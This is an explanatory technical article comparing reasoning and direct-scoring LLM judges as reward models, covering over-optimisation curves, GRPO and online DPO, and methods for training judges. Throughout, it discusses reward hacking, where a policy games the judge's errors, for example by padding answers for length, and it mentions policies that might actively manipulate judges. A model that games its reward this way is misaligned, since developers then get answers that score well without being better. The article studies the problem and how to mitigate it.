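# Reasoning judges as reward models: do they resist over-optimisation better than judges that score directly?

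## What is a judge in reinforcement learning, and what is over-optimisation?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an update to the model's weights makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, the scorer can be an ordinary program that compares the answer with a key or runs the code against tests. Nobody can write such a program for open-ended tasks like a letter of apology, a short story or career advice, so developers use a second model as the scorer. This second model is called the judge, and the model being trained is called the policy. A judge whose scores serve as training rewards is also called a reward model.

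Judges make mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. If a judge overrates long answers, the policy's answers will grow longer whether or not they improve. Researchers call it gaming, or reward hacking, when the policy earns reward through the judge's errors instead of through better answers. Over-optimisation means training past the point where quality, measured by a separate standard, starts to fall while the judge's score keeps rising.

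Some judges give their verdict immediately, while reasoning judges first write a chain of thought assessing the answer. This reasoning might make a judge harder to game, and two groups tested that by training policies against both kinds of judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues got higher-scoring policies from reasoning judges (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026), while Raychev, Lile and Rafailov mostly got them from judges that do not reason (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026).

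### One step of training

Given the prompt "Write a 100-word apology to a neighbour for a noisy party", the policy samples several answers, which differ because sampling is random. The judge receives the prompt with one answer, or with two answers side by side, and returns a verdict. A simple rule turns the verdicts into rewards. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the better-rewarded answers slightly more probable and the others slightly less. The next step repeats this process with the updated policy and new prompts. The judge usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so the answers it judges become less and less like the ones it was trained on.

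People cannot do this job because training requires too many verdicts. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, each step uses 192 prompts with two answers each, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. It therefore gives 384 verdicts a step, or about 177,000 over a run of 460 steps. People contribute earlier, if at all, by labelling the examples from which a judge learns.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way of turning such labels into a judge. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and add a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. They then fit this scalar reward model so that the gap between two rewards predicts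 the annotators' choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance that annotators prefer A, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction.

A language model that serves as a judge keeps its word-predicting layer and writes its verdict as text, following written instructions. Liu, Yu and colleagues instruct their judge to give a whole number from 0 to 9, and to put faithful execution of the user's request ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. Because such a judge produces text, it can write out its reasoning before giving the verdict, which a scalar reward model cannot do.

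### Two separate choices

A judge can score a single answer (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging), and it can do either with or without reasoning. The verdicts in this table are invented examples for the apology prompt.

| | Pointwise: score one answer | Pairwise: pick the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning** | "6" | "B" |
| **Reasoning** | "The apology is sincere and offers to make amends, but it runs to 160 words where the prompt asked for 100. Score: 6" | "A is warmer but 60 words over the limit. B keeps to the limit and still offers to make amends. Better answer: B" |

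The scalar reward model belongs in the top left cell. Its training data comes from people comparing pairs of answers, but the trained model scores one answer at a time and generates no text.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies with judges from all four cells of the table, though mostly with pointwise ones. Raychev and colleagues used only pairwise judges. Any comparison of the two studies therefore has to account for whether the judges were pointwise or pairwise, as well as whether they reasoned before judging.

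Pairwise judging takes a lot of compute when the algorithm samples many answers to each prompt. For eight answers, a pointwise judge produces eight scores, while a pairwise judge has 28 pairs to compare. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

### From verdicts to a changed policy

The two studies also differ in the algorithm that turns verdicts into an update. Liu, Yu and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and calculates an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 3, 5, 5 and 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about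 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last answer more probable and the first less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing. GRPO also caps how much any one update can gain from shifting a probability.

Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a second network to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO instead estimates this from the scores of the answers in the group, so it does not need the second network, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

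The subtraction cancels the error when a judge overrates every answer in the group by the same amount. But if the judge overrates only one answer, the error affects the update, so the policy can still learn to game the judge. GRPO can also use a pairwise judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues do this by setting each answer's reward to the share of the other answers in its group that it beats.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only pairs. It raises the preferred answer and lowers the other, measuring both against a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy as it was at the start. In offline DPO the pairs come from a fixed collection. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead had a language model choose between two fresh answers from the current policy at each step. Raychev and colleagues use this online form. The loss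 for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ the other one, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability under the frozen reference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference; Raychev and colleagues mostly set it to 0.02. If the policy starts out identical to the reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the judge changes its preference when the two answers are swapped, the pair is discarded. This removes cases where the judge favoured whichever answer came first.

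### How far the policy has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, we take many answers written by the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats and is 0 before training begins. At 6 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 400 times as probable as it was under the starting model. In a 300-word answer, this means each word is only about 2% more probable on average.

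Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, so that it is less able to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

### The gold-judge experiment

Observing over-optimisation requires a second measure of answer quality at many points in a training run, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against each smaller model, called the training judge, and recorded both judges' scores along the way. Only the training judge's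 scores were used as rewards. All the judges were scalar reward models, so the experiment provides no evidence about reasoning judges, but both of the 2026 comparisons borrow its design.

The optimisation took two forms. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, changes no weights: the policy writes n answers and the training judge's favourite is the output. Its KL divergence follows from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the change in gold score:

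- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a sets how much gold reward the early movement brings, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on unseen data at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

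The second curve has slope a − b·ln d − b, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its height is b times d. For example, with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.48.

| d | KL (nats) | Gold score, b = 0.5 | Gold score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
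| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Cutting b by a fifth raises the peak by about a third and moves it to a KL divergence 2.7 times as large. By d = 7.39, the first policy has lost all its gains, while the second is only 0.31 below its peak. The training judge's score would not show these declines. In the real runs, it eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it.

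Larger training judges had a smaller b, while a single value of a worked for all sizes under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers drifting outside the range of the training judge's own training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Under their assumptions, simple random noise in the judge's scores makes the gold score rise more slowly than the training judge's score but never makes it fall.

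A KL penalty did not help much. It made the gold score level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. This finding may depend on the experiment's settings, but Liu, Yu and colleagues later saw something similar with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. The policy gamed the judge at every penalty weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

More preference data did help, though Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Moving the policy further than the data supports therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Adding data also helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to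 300,000 raised the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. They tested the law by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, using a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, so how well it fits actual policy training is still unknown.

This design can miss over-optimisation because the gold judge is itself a model, and its scores are not human judgements. If both judges overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score keeps rising and the curve shows no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to real settings. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

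### Measuring resistance

A judge resists over-optimisation well if the gold score peaks high, peaks late, and then falls little while the training judge's score keeps rising. In the worked example, the judge with b = 0.4 does better on all three measures. Its gold score peaks at 1.79 against 1.36, at a d of 4.48 against 2.72, and falls by 0.31 against 1.36 by the last row of the table. In the formula, the three measures always agree when a is fixed, because each then depends only on b. In real runs they can disagree, and a judge could produce both a higher peak and a steeper fall.

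Peak heights can be compared only on the same gold judge's scale. Liu, Yu and colleagues mostly report scores from 0 to 9, while Raychev and colleagues use wins and losses in pairwise comparisons to compute Elo ratings, as in chess. There is no conversion between the two scales.

How late the gold score peaks is harder to interpret. Studies often report the training step at the peak, not the value of d. Within one set-up this may matter little, because Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the step count, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. But a judge whose rewards barely distinguish good answers from bad ones will move the policy slowly, and that alone will delay the peak. Even d can't be compared across algorithms. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach its peak and to decline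 from it, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. A peak at step 400 under GRPO therefore can't be treated as equivalent to one at step 400 under online DPO.

The size of the fall depends on where the run stops. A run that stops before its peak shows no fall, even if the score would have dropped sharply soon afterwards. A fall counts as over-optimisation only if the training judge's score kept rising. If both scores drop together, something else has gone wrong with the training.

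## How is a reasoning judge trained, and how does its verdict become a reward?

Developers can check a reasoning judge's verdicts during training because people or a stronger model have labelled which answer is better. They have no such labels for the reasoning, so they either train the judge to copy a stronger judge's reasoning or let it find its own. The main training methods differ in which of these they use.

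| Route | What training supervises |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing |
| Distillation | The reasoning and the verdict |
| Reinforcement learning on labelled verdicts | The verdict only |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | The reasoning and the verdict, then the verdict only |

### Prompting

Any chat model can act as a reasoning judge if its instructions ask for an assessment before the verdict. Some prompts also set out the steps. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the judge classify the task first. For a maths or coding problem, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and compares the answers against it.

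Models do not reliably write good criteria unaided. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested this on difficult chat comparisons. GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without written criteria and 75.9% with its own. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. The smaller Gemma-2-27B gained more, from 59.1% without criteria to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter needs the correct labels, so it cannot be used to judge new answers, but the gains suggest that training could improve the criteria.

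Reasoning can help a verdict only if it comes before the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted judges to write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all, and trained small policies on the verdicts. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, writing the critique after the verdict produced better policies than writing it before in all eight comparisons, though often by small margins. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Across both judges they tried, critique-first and verdict-only judging performed about equally well. These judges had not been trained to judge, so the result may not hold for the trained reasoning judges described below.

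### Distillation

In distillation, a stronger model writes out its reasoning and verdict for many examples, and the smaller judge learns to reproduce the whole text. The loss for one example is

loss = −Σ ln p(token | prompt, answers, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token, or word fragment, of the reasoning and the verdict. If 980 tokens of reasoning precede a one-token score, the score supplies about a thousandth of the terms in the sum. Most of the training signal therefore concerns how to assess an answer, not which score to give it.

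The reasoning that a judge learns to copy can be written with or without knowing the correct verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their smaller judges on the reasoning that their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, used to score about 164,000 examples. For RM-R1, a stronger model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the correct label and wrote a justification for it. This method needed only 8,700 examples, but explaining a known verdict is easier than finding an unknown one. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that a judge given the correct answer as a hint sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

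### Reinforcement learning on verdicts: J1

Training a judge with reinforcement learning requires only labelled verdicts. During this training, the judge is the policy. It samples several written judgements of the same answers, a program compares each verdict with the label, and GRPO makes the judgements with correct verdicts more probable, including their reasoning. Nothing checks the reasoning, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict by a bad argument gets the full reward.

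Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, train judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters in this way, without any human labels:

1. They build 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a language model rewrites the instruction slightly and answers the altered version, which makes a poor answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer is one with a wrong result.
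2. They put each pair into the same training batch twice, once in each order.
3. The judge writes its reasoning and names the better answer.
4. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In a stricter variant, the judge earns 1 only if it is right in both orders.
5. GRPO updates the judge.

On a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness, the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with the stricter reward changed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs when the answers swapped places, down from 36.8%. Penalising wrong verdicts or rewarding correct formatting brought no clear benefit. The researchers make the bad answers by answering a slightly different question, which may be a weakness because a policy in training may produce quite different faults.

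J1 also has a pointwise version, which scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Its training data contains no scores, so the judge scores the two answers in a pair separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. Scores of 9 and 1 therefore receive the same reward as scores of 6 and 5, and training doesn't directly reward the judge for making the gap reflect the difference in quality.

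### A more detailed reward: JudgeLRM

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, do reward the size of the scores. Their judge reads two answers together, reasons, and scores each from 1 to 10. Training uses GRPO alone, on 100,000 examples that GPT-4 had scored. The reward adds up four parts:

- Format: 1 for a correctly structured output, and −0.5 or −1 for errors.
- Order: 2 if the judge ranks the answers as GPT-4 did, otherwise −1.5.
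- Closeness: 1 if both scores match exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
- Confidence: 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as GPT-4's.

Suppose GPT-4 gave the two answers 8 and 5.

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
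| 10 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 and 6 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A tie counts as a wrong order here, which discourages the judge from giving equal scores to unequal answers. Without the closeness and confidence parts, the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 score, a measure of agreement with human labels, fell from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens also lowered the score, from 75.1 to 71.3.

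### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

RM-R1 and the judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues go through both stages. After distillation, RM-R1 receives a reward of +1 for a correct pairwise verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Chen, Li and colleagues added this second stage to RM-R1 because a judge trained only by distillation tends to overfit to patterns in its examples.

Liu, Wang and colleagues train their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on filtered judgements from pretrained judges rather than from a stronger teacher. They sample several judgements of each example, discard those with wrong verdicts, and drop examples where every judgement was right, since these are too easy to learn from. After fine-tuning the judge on what remains, they train it using GRPO with a reward of +1 or −1. The judge writes its own principles and critiques, then gives pointwise scores from 1 to 10. It can score one answer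 or several in the same pass. With several, it gets +1 only if the best answer scores strictly higher than all the others.

Liu, Yu and colleagues use a graded reward for their pointwise judges. With gold score s and predicted score ŝ on the 0–9 scale, it is

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

The 81 is the square of the largest possible error. An unusable output gets a reward of −1. If the gold score is 7, a prediction of 7 gets 1, a prediction of 4 gets 0.89, and a prediction of 0 gets 0.40.

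GRPO compares rewards within a group, so a judgement that earns 0.89 can still be strongly discouraged. If three sampled judgements correctly predict 7 and one predicts 4, the advantages are +0.58 for each correct prediction and −1.73 for the 4, exactly as they would be if the 4 had earned nothing. But one much worse sample can make an inaccurate judgement more probable. For predictions of 7, 6, 4 and 0, the advantages are +0.73, +0.68, +0.29 and −1.71, so the update favours the judgement that was three points off. An unusable output in place of the 0 would raise that judgement's advantage further. This may help explain why the reinforcement learning stage mostly improved formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

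Skipping distillation lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 89.3 to 86.0, where 100 is perfect agreement. Policies trained with the two kinds of judge were very different, even though this gap looks modest.

### One reward for a whole judgement

These methods all treat judging as a task with a right answer, like a maths problem. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, argue that this discards a useful feature of the Bradley–Terry model, which makes a scalar reward model learn most from pairs it still ranks wrongly. A plain correct-or-incorrect reward has no such weighting.

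Their method, BTPO, restores it. The judge reasons about one answer, then the researchers ask it "Is this response good?" and measure the probability that it says "Yes". Different chains of thought give different probabilities, so they sample four chains per answer and average the probabilities. If p⁺ is the average for the preferred answer and p⁻ is the average for the other, the predicted chance of the correct preference is p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻). The update is weighted by the remainder, p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻). If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the weight is only 0.1. If the judge ranks the pair incorrectly, with p⁺ at 0.3 and p⁻ at 0.6, the weight is 0.67.

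In tests on three kinds of preference data, judges trained with BTPO did better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and judges trained with GRPO did worse. Removing the weight from BTPO cut a 3-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on maths from 81.6% to 62.1%. These GRPO judges had no distillation stage, which may have lowered their accuracy. But the published RM-R1 judge, which had one, reached only 55.0% on the maths pairs, against 85.4% for a BTPO judge built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

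A related difficulty is that GRPO gives one reward to the whole text, so when a judgement fails, the reward does not distinguish bad reasoning from good reasoning followed by the wrong score. In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate reasoning from scoring in a judge for generated videos. They use GRPO to train the written reasoning and a Bradley–Terry loss to train the final score directly. An added output layer produces that score from the video and the reasoning. During the initial training they randomly hide the reasoning, so that the score does not come to depend on it alone.

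### Turning verdicts into rewards

Online DPO can use a pairwise verdict directly, but GRPO needs a number for every answer in the group. The simplest choice is a pointwise judge's raw score, but a 0–9 scale allows only ten different rewards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues get finer rewards from the same judge by using its probabilities. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. If these are 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, the reward is

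0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

Another answer whose most likely score is also 7 might receive 6.8, so the policy can still learn from the difference.

Reasoning tends to narrow this spread, because the chain of thought has often settled the verdict before the judge writes it. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a pointwise judge that reasons first gave the favourable label a probability below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving 11.7% in between. With probabilities this extreme, the weighted score is nearly the same as the raw one.

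Sampling several chains of thought can restore some detail. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from repeated judgements. If two answers both score 7 on the first judgement, two more judgements might give 8 and 7 to one answer and 7 and 7 to the other, for totals of 22 and 21. Liu, Wang and colleagues also train a separate scalar model to recognise faulty judgements and use it to guide how the scores are combined.

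Pairwise judges need a different way to convert verdicts into rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues, for example, use each answer's win rate against the others in its group. If the judge ranks eight answers consistently, the rewards are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The best answer therefore gets the same advantage whether it is much better than the rest or only slightly better.

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) develops this idea in two forms. Self-competitive ranking counts an answer's wins against the others in its group. The judge can vote several times on each pair, and if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the method drops the preference with the least support to recover a consistent order. Anchor-guided ranking counts wins against a fixed set of reference answers from an earlier model. Fixed anchors keep the standard from shifting as the policy improves, but if all the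 policy's answers beat every anchor, they would receive identical rewards again.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared both forms with the common method of rewarding an answer with the judge's probability of preferring it to a single reference answer. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark was 35.8% with the probability reward, 38.7% with self-competitive ranking and 39.4% with anchors. Using eight votes per comparison raised the anchor result to 41.3%. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain over the probability reward, because with smaller judges that method still scored lower when it made as many calls to the judge. But a language model also scored the benchmark, and the researchers selected the best checkpoint of each run on a validation set. The experiment therefore does not show whether ranking-based rewards delay over-optimisation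 or reduce the decline that follows.

### Why ties matter

If the judge gives all eight answers in a GRPO group a score of 7, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, no matter how much reasoning the judge wrote.

Near-ties cause a different problem. If seven answers score 7 and one scores 8, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the 8 an advantage of +2.65 and each 7 an advantage of −0.38. The whole update then depends on a one-point difference that may be due to chance.

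Zhang and colleagues measured ties as the share of answer pairs with equal rewards and as the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. In a group with six answers at 0.8, one at 0.6 and one at 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%, but the policy can still learn from the group. They compared judges that marked each criterion of a rubric true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced tied pairs in all eight settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed with the reference labels less often than that judge's true-or-false verdicts did. Distinguishing more answers can thus make a judge more useful for training without making it more accurate.

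Pairwise judging can also produce unreliable rewards. Whitehouse and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter judges on the same benchmark. The pointwise judge gave equal scores to 9.4% of pairs, and averaging several scores reduced these ties further. The pairwise judge trained on both orders reversed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the answers changed places. Win rates rarely tie, but they rank even answers of equal quality, so the policy learns from noise.

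The same difficulty arises when judges are trained. *RM-R1*, for example, gives the same reward to all judgements that pick the same side. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge for a model specialising in Indian languages, and in 78% of groups every judgement earned the same reward. Its developers added a penalty for inaccurate scores, so that judgements with the same verdict could still earn different rewards. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because that would have magnified tiny differences in the penalty.

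### What judging costs

The 28 pairwise verdicts for a group of eight answers become 56 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. A non-reasoning judge writes little more than the verdict each time. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained pointwise reasoning judges at three levels of effort, which wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning on average. At those lengths, judging the answers to a single prompt would take this many tokens:

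| Reasoning per verdict | 8 pointwise verdicts | 28 pairwise verdicts | 56 verdicts, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 344 | 1,204 | 2,408 |
| 200 tokens | 1,600 | 5,600 | 11,200 |
| 982 tokens | 7,856 | 27,496 | 54,992 |

The figures in the pairwise columns are probably too low, since comparing two answers takes more tokens than assessing one. J1's pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens, compared with 300 to 400 for its pointwise judge.

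Voting multiplies the number of verdicts, so self-competitive ranking of eight answers needs 224 with eight votes per pair. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when the group is large compared with the number of anchors. Eight answers and eight anchors require 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 needed to compare the answers with each other. With 32 answers and eight anchors, 256 comparisons replace 496. Yet with eight answers and eight anchors, Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that training was faster with anchors, taking 10.6 hours instead of 13.2 with self-competitive ranking. Generating the anchors in advance does not explain the shorter time, because self-competitive ranking needs no anchors.

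Even pointwise reasoning judges take a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, and a full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. They therefore limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while their non-reasoning judges went up to 14 billion.

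## Are reasoning judges more accurate, and does accuracy predict what they teach?

Reasoning takes a judge more computation, but it could make its verdicts more accurate. Researchers usually measure static accuracy, the share of a judge's verdicts that match the labels on a fixed set of answers. A common test is RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so guessing would score 50%. Its four categories are ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning, which includes maths and code.

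### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as pairwise judges in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, so each one could judge the same pairs both ways. They also tried other ways of helping the non-reasoning judge. The table shows the largest judge's accuracy, averaged over the four categories, and its compute relative to giving the verdict alone.

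| Method | Mean accuracy | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Verdict only, several samples combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric in the prompt | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

The compute figures count arithmetic operations. They understate the delay that reasoning adds, because a model can process its input in parallel but must generate its reasoning one token at a time.

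Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points at all three judge sizes. For the largest judge, it added 19 points on both hard chat and reasoning problems, but only one point on ordinary chat, where accuracy was already 95%. On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%). Reasoning did not make up for the smallest judge's weakness on hard chat and safety, where its accuracy stayed below 50%.

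Reasoning also made the largest judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the two answers swapped places, the judge kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, the figures were 91.8% and 86.6%. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, they were 83.5% and 73.9%. The padding test is relevant to gaming because a policy can easily learn to write longer answers. But the researchers chose these changes in advance, and a policy in training can find others.

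Jayarao and colleagues used models that had no special training as judges. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares trained ones. Its developers trained a pairwise reasoning judge, RRM, using GRPO and a pool of about 420,000 labelled pairs. They also built DirectJudge from the same base models and training data, but trained it to give its verdict at once. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
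|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

RRM's overall lead came entirely from the reasoning category. Averaged over the other three categories, DirectJudge was ahead by 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 32 billion. On PandaLM, a test of general instruction-following, RRM agreed with human labels slightly more often, by 2.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.1 at 32 billion. Reasoning therefore helped little outside problems with checkable answers, even though DirectJudge may have been at a disadvantage because the base models had already learned to reason at length.

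RRM did much better at best-of-n selection than Skywork-Reward, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters. Given 32 answers to each exam question in maths, science and general knowledge, the 32-billion-parameter RRM ran a knockout tournament and picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time. Skywork-Reward did so 55.8% of the time, although it had scored higher than RRM on RewardBench, a static test, by 94.3% to 91.2%.

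The developers also trained policies on RRM's verdicts. In a GRPO run, RRM compared each of eight answers with four randomly chosen rivals, and the resulting Elo rating served as the answer's reward. The policy's accuracy on two exam benchmarks rose steadily, although the training used no reference answers. In a separate experiment with offline DPO, labels from the larger RRM raised a policy's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions, from 18.3 to 55.4. Labels from GPT-4o raised it to 51.9, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlapped. The developers did not train a policy on DirectJudge's verdicts, so the experiments cannot show whether reasoning made RRM's verdicts better for training.

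### When reasoning discards useful uncertainty

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that reasoning often lowers a judge's accuracy. They prompted GPT-4o and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge answers either directly or after writing a brief explanation. The judges either scored answers from 1 to 9, one or two at a time, or named the better of two answers. For the scores, the researchers compared the most probable value with the probability-weighted mean that Liu, Yu and colleagues use as a reward.

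When the researchers took the mean of a judge's score distribution, judging without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two scoring formats and five test sets. Small pointwise judges gained the most from dropping the reasoning. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without, while GPT-4o scored 87.4% and 88.0%. Llama gained less when the researchers used only the most probable score, scoring 69.6% with reasoning and 72.2% without.

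Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to the same narrowing of the distribution that Wang, Zhu and colleagues observed. Before a judge writes anything, its probabilities can reflect several possible assessments of an answer, but writing one of them discards the rest. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench averaged 10.3% of the scale without reasoning and 3.9% with it.

Suppose, for example, that half of the assessments a judge might write of answer A lead to an 8 and half to a 6. For answer B, 30% lead to an 8 and 70% to a 6. If the judge's immediate probabilities match these shares, the mean scores are 7.0 and 6.6, so A always wins. If the judge instead writes one randomly chosen assessment of each answer, A wins 35% of the time, B wins 15%, and they tie 50%. Repeated judgements, as in DeepSeek-GRM, would recover the difference, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not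 test this.

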